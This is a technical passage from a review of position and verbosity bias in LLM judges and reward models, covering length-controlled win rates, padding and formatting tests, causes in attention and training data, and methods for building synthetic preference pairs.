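$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{model wins}) = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x.$$

Here $m$ is the model under evaluation and $b$ is the baseline. The $\theta$ terms are their general quality, and the $\ell$ terms are the lengths of their answers. The coefficient $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off, reaching 0.76 at a gap of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect the two models differently.

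After estimating these coefficients, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all instructions. This length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, $\phi$ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its log-odds of winning are 0.76, which gives a raw win rate of 68%. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0 and the win rate is 50%.

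The adjustment makes the leaderboard much less sensitive to instructions about length:

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Adjusted: verbose | Adjusted: standard | Adjusted: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
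| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |

It also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could still be due to chance. Models with short answers moved up the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places.

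A regression can show that short answers lose, but not whether they lose because the judge prefers length or because they leave something out. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by attacking their own method. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, a fair score for a set of mostly truncated answers. A plain version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and corrected for it, which raised the win rate to 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of $\phi$, which lowers the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

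A less artificial test supports the same objection. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, recruited 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry to compare pairs of answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers in each pair. One was its ordinary answer, and it wrote the other when told to be concise, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical.

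| Instruction | Human win rate | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers by Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. In all nine comparisons, the raw win rate was closer to the human win rate than the length-controlled rate was, with an average difference of 3.9 percentage points compared with 13.6. People valued the additional detail, and the length adjustment removed most of the credit for it. People disliked GPT-4's concise answers even more than the LLM judge did, so on this material the judge's preference for length was no stronger than the human one.

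This doesn't refute length-controlled win rates, which estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long. The human raters compared answers of very different lengths, and some of their preference for detail may have been bias. The two studies also differed in what made answers longer. On a leaderboard, differences in length may come largely from each model's default style, such as adding an introduction and a summary to every answer, whereas an instruction to be detailed changes the content. Adjusting for length is easier to defend when the extra length comes from style than when it comes from content, but the regression applies the same correction to both.

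It also applies the same $\phi$ to all of a model's answers. In Saito and colleagues' experiment with three creative prompts, the relation between length and GPT-4's verdicts had a different shape for each prompt, so they warned that correcting for verbosity afterwards would be hard. The right correction probably differs between a question that needs one date and one that needs an essay.

### Separating length from information

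Hu and colleagues argue that judges respond mainly to the information in an answer, and to length only because longer answers usually contain more of it. They write the quality $Q$ that a judge perceives in an answer as depending on two parts:

$$Q \propto D + H.$$

$D$, which they call desirability, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. $H$, the information mass, depends on length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is generally the uncertainty about a text that remains once the question is known.

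One set of experiments was designed to change desirability, $D$, while keeping $H$ about the same. One condition used three copies of GPT-4's answer in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. This version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 was asked to fill with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, as did biased, illogical and toxic answers. To test the role of information, another set compared concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Entropy and win rate both rose from concise to ordinary to detailed answers.

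They also had GPT-4 answer within set word limits, and compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The win rate peaks at around 700 words and then falls slightly, even though entropy keeps rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which lowers $D$.

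These experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 did not simply count words. They are weaker support for the formula, which is an assumption about how the two parts combine. Desirability is also so flexible that it is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory, since a long answer's win can be explained by its information and its loss by low desirability.

Choosing the longer answer can be a mistake even when every sentence in it adds information, because the user may not need that information. In one case that Hu and colleagues describe, the user wanted to know whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 picked an answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter one that human raters preferred. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the question didn't call for it.

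AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval, counters verbosity bias by comparing answers of similar length. It has five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and matches each answer with a reference in the same range. With this matching, the judge's win rates for three kinds of GPT-4 answers were within about one percentage point of the human win rates. In the human comparisons, concise answers won 29.6% of the time against matched references, up from 10.8% against the ordinary ones. Matching avoids a regression's assumptions about how length affects verdicts, but it requires new reference answers and cannot reward a model for choosing an appropriate length.

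The method can also show how much of an apparent improvement comes from length. DPO training lengthened the average answer of Tülu 2 70B, an open chatbot, from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of the improvement remained when the reference answers were about as long as the model's.

### Padded and truncated answers with later judges

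Soumik tested padding again in April to June 2025, with five judges and more varied questions. Of the 375 pairs in his dataset, 75 test length. For 50 of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and an expansion that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The judges could declare a tie, which Soumik considered the right verdict. He measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

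The other 25 pairs each contain a thorough answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer is better.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs | Accuracy, truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

A judge that always picks the longer answer would get every truncated pair right, so these pairs are informative only when combined with the padded pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had no clear preference for padding but preferred complete answers to truncated ones, as a judge that responds to quality should. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding and made the most mistakes on the truncated pairs.

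The paper's summary claim that all five judges prefer brevity contradicts its own figures, in which three of the five scores are positive. The claim appears to be left over from an earlier analysis in which Soumik confused an answer's position with its length. The corrected scores use the actual lengths.

Even the corrected scores are imprecise. If a judge declares few ties, chance can move a score based on 50 pairs by about 0.28 in either direction. The preferences of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained by chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's may not be, and Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for brevity could easily be noise. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs, so the score doesn't always measure a preference for padding.

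The order of the answers could also have affected the scores, because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would have scored +0.36, though none of the five judges is that extreme. In Soumik's own MT-Bench comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first answer 212 times and the second 171 times out of 400, a difference of 0.10. The same preference for the first answer here would add about 0.04 to its score. Even a preference of 0.25, which Norman and colleagues measured for this model, would add only about 0.09, so position bias would explain only part of its +0.24 score.

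Choosing the elaborated version may not always have been a mistake. Someone who asks a mathematics question may benefit from a slower explanation even if it contains no new facts, and Soumik did not compare the judges' choices on these pairs with human ones. The judges' preferences also depended on the prompt. When it required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. A score measured under one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model under another.

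### Formatting can look like length

Soumik found the largest effect for style. He presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, and averaged the results over both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing.

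Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the judges' rates on the same pairs ranged from 53% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is large.

A preference for formatting can look like verbosity bias because longer answers often have more headings and lists. Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference for padded answers but a strong one for markdown, so it would appear to favour length on a leaderboard where longer answers are also more heavily formatted. A regression that includes length but not formatting would have the same problem, since $\phi$ would absorb part of the effect of formatting. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression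 can include other features, such as the presence of lists.

### Is the preference for length disappearing?

Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias is now small. For 21 judges, they calculated the linear correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.0032 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0018 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0007 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers limit their conclusion to the one set of judging instructions they used.

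However, the same test gave correlations close to zero for the two judges with the strongest preference for the longer answer in Soumik's experiment, 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a correlation near zero is weak evidence that a judge has no verbosity bias. The measure does not hold quality constant, so if the longer answers in a test set are slightly worse on average, a judge's preference for longer answers and its preference for better ones can cancel out. Padded pairs would be a better test of the 2026 judges, because the quality gap in each pair is known in advance.

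Some reward models now err in the opposite direction. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found that ten common reward models all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones, and ordinary ones above concise ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with objectively correct answers. A language model rewrote solutions to be at least two to three times as long while keeping the same final answer. The test was whether the reward models scored correct solutions above incorrect ones.

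| Reward model | Accuracy, correct solution concise | Accuracy, correct solution verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The model based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, was far more accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. AllenAI's model had the largest gap of the four and did little better than chance when the correct solution was verbose.

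## Where do the two biases come from, and what do synthetic pairs add?

Both biases can run in either direction. Some judges favour the first answer and others the second. In *One Bias After Another*, a verbose correct solution made some reward models more accurate and others less accurate. An explanation therefore has to account for a bias's direction as well as its existence. The main candidate causes of position bias are the architecture of language models, a preference for certain labels such as the letter A, and training data in which the preferred answer appears too often in one position. The main candidate cause of verbosity bias is training data in which the better answer is usually the longer one.

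### How order enters the calculation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad j \le i,$$

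where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors with $d$ entries that the model computes from the two tokens and their positions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, point out that the order of two passages can affect a transformer's output only through causal attention and position encoding, because the other operations give the same result wherever a passage appears. Causal attention is the condition $j \le i$, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In a pairwise comparison, the model therefore processes answer A without information about answer B, but processes B with A available. Position encoding changes $q_i$ and $k_j$ according to where the tokens are. The most common kind, rotary position encoding, tends to give nearby tokens more weight.

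To test how causal attention and rotary position encoding each affect position bias, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They ran the model normally, then with attention between documents switched off but position encoding intact. From the difference, they concluded that causal attention generally favours content near the start of the prompt, while rotary encoding generally favours content near the end. If this is right, a judge's preference for an answer's position depends partly on which effect is stronger. However, the model in this experiment had to find a fact in a document, which is a different task from comparing two answers.

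Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that order cannot affect the output if both components treat the passages symmetrically. Position bias therefore requires at least one component to treat them asymmetrically. In nearly all LLM judges both do, but Norman and colleagues still found almost no position bias in some of them, so the architecture makes the bias possible without determining its size.

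*One Bias After Another* allows a rough comparison between architectures. In a test that moved the correct answer among several listed choices, every reward model's accuracy depended on the answer's position. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last choice, while the others favoured the first. DeBERTa does not use causal attention, so each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The contrast fits the idea that causal attention favours early content, but DeBERTa is only one model, and it also differs from the others in age and training data.

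### A preference for the label

As the renaming test of Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed, an apparent preference for a slot can really be a preference for its label.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on the original questions, 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to option A, and 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to option D.

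To measure the preference, they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. A model with no preference would score near zero. They then separated the label from the place in two ways. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that the options might appear as B, D, A, C and any letter could stand in any place. In the other they removed the letters, and the model had to give the text of an option instead. GPT-3.5 produced these results on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of science questions:

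| Labels | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters made little difference to GPT-3.5's spread between letters, though it should have reduced the spread if the model had preferred certain places. Removing the letters nearly eliminated the spread, so most of the bias was a preference for particular letters. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, however, still had a pronounced bias without letters, which points to an effect of place. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on these two test sets, perhaps because the preferences for a letter and for a place had partly cancelled each other out.

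Zheng, Zhou and colleagues describe the model's choice as the product of a prior preference for each letter and a judgment of each option's content. With two answers, this becomes

$$\text{logit}\,P(A) = \log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} + \log\frac{c_A}{c_B},$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the prior probabilities of the letters and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the probabilities based on content alone. The formula has the same form as the order-effect model of Cai and colleagues, with the letter term in place of $b$. A prior of 60% for A corresponds to $b = 0.41$, and the judge then picks A in 60% of comparisons between equally good answers. As long as A always marks the first answer, the estimated prior will also include any preference for the slot.

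These experiments mostly read the answer from the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) questions that method because newer models often write a nuanced reply instead of a bare letter. A judge that explains itself before its verdict may behave differently, but explaining does not reliably remove the preference. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its spread on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5.

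### Unbalanced labels in training

A model could learn to prefer a letter if that letter is the correct answer more often than the others in its training data. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues considered this explanation but found no consistent pattern among models of the same family, such as the four sizes of Llama, despite their shared training data. They suggest that the data interact with model size and training settings. Since they did not vary the labels themselves, their finding is evidence only against a simple version of the explanation, and the data could still have some influence.

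A model that learns to write verdicts picks up position bias more directly, because supervised fine-tuning rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the training data. If A is the correct verdict in 60% of the training pairs, a judge that cannot tell two answers apart does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the chosen answer always comes first, the judge can get every training pair right by always answering A.

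### How length becomes a shortcut

Length can predict the label in a similar way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to questions, labeled by human preference. Stack contains answers from technical forums, labeled by upvotes. RLCD is synthetic. A model wrote both answers under different prompts, one of which might include a request for unhelpful output, and the prompts determined which answer was labeled as chosen. The longer answer was chosen in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs.

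A simple calculation shows how such an imbalance can become a bias. Suppose that the longer answer is the chosen one in 70% of training pairs. Length alone then gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, that the longer answer is better. A judge that combines length with everything else it has learned can multiply the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{longer wins})}{P(\text{shorter wins})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times r.$$

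Here $q$ is the share of training pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one, and $r$ is the odds for the longer answer from all other evidence. If the other evidence favours the shorter answer 2 to 1, $r$ is 0.5 and the combined odds are 1.17 to 1. The judge still picks the longer answer with a probability of 0.54. The table gives this probability for three training sets:

| Longer answer chosen in training | Other evidence 2 to 1 for the shorter | Other evidence even | Other evidence 2 to 1 for the longer |
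|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The judge follows the other evidence when the longer answer wins half of the training pairs. If the longer answer wins only 30% of them, the judge becomes biased against length and gives the longer answer less than an even chance, even when the other evidence favours it 2 to 1.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if length and the other evidence are independent given which answer is better. In practice they often overlap. A longer answer may win because it contains more correct details, and a judge that credits both the details and the length counts the details twice. When the assumption does hold, using length makes the judge more accurate on pairs like those in its training data. But it can cause errors when length is unrelated to quality, as with a padded copy of a good answer.

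Of the three reward models, the one trained on WebGPT had the strongest correlation between an answer's length and its score, at 0.72, although by this calculation the imbalance in WebGPT should hardly matter, since 55.7% gives odds of only 1.26 to 1. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each model separated the two answers in every training pair. For most pairs the gap in score stayed close to zero, which means the models learned little from them. When the models were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, including when they were wrong. In the formula, $r$ was close to 1 for most pairs because the models had learned little besides length that separated the answers, so even weak odds from length could decide the result.

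A model trained to score well with such a reward model writes longer answers. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

They also tested whether the imbalance was the cause. They removed pairs until, for each size of the gap in length, the longer answer was the chosen one as often as the rejected one, and then trained new reward models:

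| Dataset | Correlation of length and score, original | Correlation, balanced | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

Stack provides the best evidence that the imbalance matters, because the balanced model no longer favoured longer answers there and its accuracy was still well above chance. The WebGPT result is harder to interpret because the balanced model was close to guessing, and a model that has learned almost nothing has no strong preferences, including for length.

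On the synthetic pairs, balancing barely reduced the correlation. The request for an unhelpful answer may have changed more than the answer's length. If it also produced vague or evasive answers, a reward model could learn to reward detail and directness, which may correlate with length in new answers. The model could then give long answers high scores without using length itself. All three datasets date from before 2024 and the models output only a score, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges that write out a verdict.

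Attention could also favour longer answers, because they have more tokens to receive it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues met a similar problem when designing their order-independent model, which ranks passages by the attention they receive. When they summed the attention over a passage's tokens instead of averaging it, the position bias disappeared but a length bias replaced it. Because the model was modified, this is at most a hint about ordinary judges.

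### Strong and weak writers

A judge can learn to use any difference that a recipe for synthetic pairs creates between chosen and rejected answers as a shortcut. Order is easier to fix than length, because a developer can shuffle the two answers just before training to remove any link between position and label. Shuffling doesn't remove a link between length and label, because moving an answer doesn't change its length.

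The simplest way to make a synthetic pair is to label a strong model's answer as chosen and a weak model's answer as rejected. These labels are easy to produce and often right, but every consistent difference between the two models' answers also predicts the label, including length, formatting and tone. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) examined the training data of several open judges. GPT-4 had written most of the chosen answers, and its answers tend to be long. In most of these datasets, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one more often than it was shorter.

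They suggest this explains why four such judges failed more than 80% of the cases in a test of length bias. The comparison is some evidence for this, but Llama 2 70B, a general chatbot, failed every case, so the bias may also have sources other than a judge's training pairs.

RLCD shows that having the same model write both answers in a pair doesn't remove the link between length and label. The two answers came from different prompts, and the resulting link was stronger than in either of the other two datasets.

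### Labels from a teacher model

A developer can also collect two answers without knowing which is better and have a stronger model, the teacher, compare them. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used GPT-4's judgments in this way to train *JudgeLM*. PandaLM and Auto-J, two other open judges from the period, also learned from labels supplied by a model.

A teacher model with a position bias passes it on to the student model if the student sees the answers in the same order. If the teacher picks the first of two equally good answers two times out of three, a student trained on those verdicts will learn the same preference. If the developer shuffles the answers after labelling and moves each label with its answer, the teacher's mistakes become random label errors that don't depend on the order the student sees. When the training data also include the teacher's written explanation, the developer has to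 update its references to the two answers to match the new order.

Adding each pair in both orders does not work for length. If the teacher picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, the longer answer is still the chosen one in 70% of those pairs after the swap, and the student learns the 2.33-to-1 odds calculated above. Zhu and colleagues list position, knowledge and format, but not length, as the key biases in training a judge, and they add each pair in both orders to address position bias.

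The teacher's instructions can discourage a preference for length. *PandaLM* (2023) prompted its teacher to consider correctness first, but also relative conciseness and unnecessary repetition. The same prompt listed comprehensiveness, which favors longer answers.

A formula can do something similar for human ratings. HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, comes with recommended weights for turning the ratings into a preference: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. An answer that is one point more verbose and otherwise equal therefore loses by 0.4, but if it is also one point more complex, it wins by 0.15.

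### Good answers to a slightly different question

The method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) needs no human preferences and no teacher that compares answers. The researchers selected 20,582 real user instructions that required reasoning. For each one, Mixtral 8x22B wrote an ordinary answer, which became the chosen answer. It then modified the instruction into a closely related one with a different meaning and wrote a good answer to that. This second answer became the rejected one because it responds to the wrong instruction.

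Both answers are serious attempts by the same model, so there is no obvious reason for either to be longer. Their lengths may still differ, since a modified question may call for a longer or shorter answer than the original. The chosen answer is also likely to share more words with the instruction, and a judge could learn to rely on that overlap instead of checking whether the answer is right.

The researchers also made pairs by asking the model directly for a bad answer. Llama 3 70B scored 75.4 on RewardBench before training, 80.7 after training on these pairs, and 83.8 after training on the pairs made with altered instructions. Deliberately bad answers may be too easy to recognise, so the judge learns less from them.

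After making the pairs, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues put the two answers in each pair in random order and sampled 15 written judgments of the pair from the current judge. They kept one judgment that agreed with the known label and discarded the pair if none did. They then trained the judge on these judgments and repeated the process with the improved judge.

This filter can bring back a bias that the random order had removed. Suppose the judge favours the first slot, and on a very hard pair it is right 10% of the time when the better answer comes first and 2% when it comes second. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is then 79% in the first case and 26% in the second, so the better answer comes first in three quarters of the very hard pairs that pass the filter. On easier pairs the effect is negligible, because a judge that is right even half the time will almost always succeed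 at least once.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also selected equal numbers of training examples with the verdicts A and B, which corrects the overall imbalance. A judge that favours long answers would similarly distort the set of hard pairs, by losing more of those with a short better answer. Balancing the verdicts has no effect on this distortion, so the developer would have to balance the lengths as well.

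Although no person labelled these pairs, human preferences may still influence the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-training methods of this kind still start from a model that has had supervised training, and use prompts and judging formats that people wrote. If the starting model has learned to favour long answers, it can pass that preference on through the filter.

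A simpler method pairs existing answers with the wrong prompts. Singhal and colleagues made new pairs in which the rejected answer to one prompt became the chosen answer, and the preferred answer to a different prompt became the rejected one. Because preferred answers tend to be longer, the rejected answer in these new pairs tends to be the longer one. Adding the pairs lowered the correlation between length and score on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, although they were not designed to counter length bias.

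### Right and wrong solutions

A developer can sample several solutions to a mathematics problem from one model and check them against the known answer. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for EvalPlanner, their judge from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had Mixtral solve problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not. They added the resulting 4,141 pairs to 17,588 pairs from *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

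The label comes from the final answer, so a labeller's preference for length can't affect it. Both solutions also address the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't make the incorrect ones longer. But length can still predict the label. Correct solutions will be longer if the model's mistakes mostly come from skipped steps, and shorter if it tends to write rambling solutions when it can't solve a problem. The direction of the effect may differ between models or problem sets, but it is easy to measure before training. The label can also be misleading, because a solution with faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

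Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same combination of pairs for *J1*, a judge trained with GRPO. *Self-Taught Evaluators*, EvalPlanner and J1 therefore share much of their data, and any imbalance in the original pairs could affect all three. Similar results from them are weaker evidence than similar results from three independent datasets. EvalPlanner and J1 train on each pair in both orders, so the pairs themselves do not favour either position.

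### Fluent answers that are wrong

Park and colleagues designed the OffsetBias pairs to counter the biases that judges already have. In each pair, the rejected answer contains a serious error but has qualities that judges tend to like. The team first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that exploited a named bias, but it had difficulty producing answers that were hard enough to reject. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, and the team settled on two methods.

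For the off-topic pairs, GPT-4 writes an instruction that resembles the original but asks for something else, and a second prompt checks that the two differ. The chosen answer responds to the original instruction and comes from a weaker model, GPT-3.5, or from the reference answers in an existing dataset. The rejected answer is GPT-4's response to the altered instruction. In one example, the original asks for ten ways to conserve energy, and the chosen answer is a list of ten short items. The rejected answer is longer and more detailed, but it lists ten ways to save water, each explained in a sentence or two.

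Unlike in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, where one model wrote both answers, the stronger model here usually writes the wrong answer, so the habits of a strong writer count against an answer.

For the other pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a wrong fact, an incomplete answer, irrelevant material, a necessary detail left out or a drift away from the instruction. GPT-4 then checks that the answer is wrong. In one example, the instruction is to explain the metaphor "He was a beacon of hope." The chosen answer explains it in one sentence, while the rejected one describes how lighthouses guide ships and never returns to the metaphor.

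Finally, Park and colleagues removed every pair that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on other preference data had judged correctly. Together with the checks for faulty answers, this removed about 60% of the material. The remaining 8,504 pairs consist of 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 with planted errors.

In this dataset, the rejected answer is longer more often than the chosen one, as the researchers intended. The difficulty filter probably adds to this imbalance. If the judges used as filters favour long answers, they will correctly reject many short wrong answers, and the filter will remove those pairs. The filter may also keep some mislabelled pairs, because a judge that picks the better answer in such a pair appears to have made a mistake.

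Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and recommend it only as an addition to other data. They added theirs to 71,800 ordinary pairs, and it made up about 11% of the total. Suppose the longer answer is chosen in 60% of the ordinary pairs and 20% of the new ones. It is then chosen in 56% of the combined data, and the odds that it is chosen fall from 1.5 to about 1.26. The new pairs would then weaken the preference for longer answers without reversing it.

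The calculation may understate their influence because it treats every pair equally. With the usual loss for choosing between two answers, the strength of the correction is proportional to the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong answer. If the judge assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, the strength is 0.1, and if it assigns 0.2, the strength is 0.8. A hard pair can therefore count as much as eight easy ones at first, and the difficulty filter selects hard pairs.

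### Edits that change only the length

The most direct way to control length is to take an answer and change only its length. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested judges this way with repeated lists, and Soumik did so with padded answers. A developer could turn similar edits into training pairs. But if the padded copy always loses, a judge could get every pair right by choosing the shorter answer, and it would learn a bias toward shorter answers.

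Pairs in which a complete answer beats a truncated copy can prevent this. If both kinds are equally common and have similar gaps in length, the judge can't use length to pick the better answer and has to determine whether the additional text is useful. If the padding does no harm, the developer can instead label the pair a tie. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula then learns to give both versions the same score.

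Some of Soumik's padded answers turned out shorter than the originals, so a developer who uses a model to write such edits has to check their lengths. When the model expands an answer, it may also add headings, a friendlier tone or a new mistake, and the judge can learn to use any of these instead of length.

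## Does training on both answer orders remove position bias?

Training on both orders reduces position bias but doesn't remove it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of J1 on every pair in both orders, and its verdict still flipped on 37% of the pairs in a large test set when the order was reversed. Teaching a judge to tell good answers from bad ones has often improved its consistency more than training on both orders has.

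Small untrained models often give inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, so training has a lot to correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models compare 1,120 answer pairs in both orders, and counted a verdict as consistent only if the model chose the same answer both times or called a tie both times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Llama 3 8B was less consistent than a judge choosing at random among A, B and a tie, which would be inconsistent on 67% of pairs.

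### What swapping does to the training loss

Swap augmentation adds a second copy of each training pair, with the answers in the opposite order and the verdict changed to match. The better answer then comes first in exactly half of the examples, so a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time. Randomly ordering the answers in each pair gives nearly the same balance without the second copy.

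The effect on a judge's slot preference follows from the order-effect model of Cai and colleagues. Let $b$ be the preference for the first slot, and let $m$ be the log-odds that the judge gives the better answer from content alone. In supervised fine-tuning, the two copies of a pair together contribute the loss

$$-\log\sigma(m+b)-\log\sigma(m-b).$$

For any $m$, this sum is smallest when $b$ is zero, so training pushes the slot preference toward zero. But the loss usually falls further when the judge gets better at telling the answers apart. Suppose the judge detects no difference in quality ($m = 0$) and has a slot preference of $b = 0.69$. It picks the better answer with probability two thirds in one order and one third in the other, and its loss is 1.50. Removing the slot preference lowers the loss to 1.39. If the judge instead learns to pick the better answer with probability two thirds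 in both orders, the loss falls to 0.81.

Removing the slot preference barely lowers the loss on easy pairs. If the judge would give the better answer a probability of 98% based on content alone ($m = 4$), the same slot preference adds 0.009 to the loss, compared with 0.12 when the judge scores the two answers equally on content.

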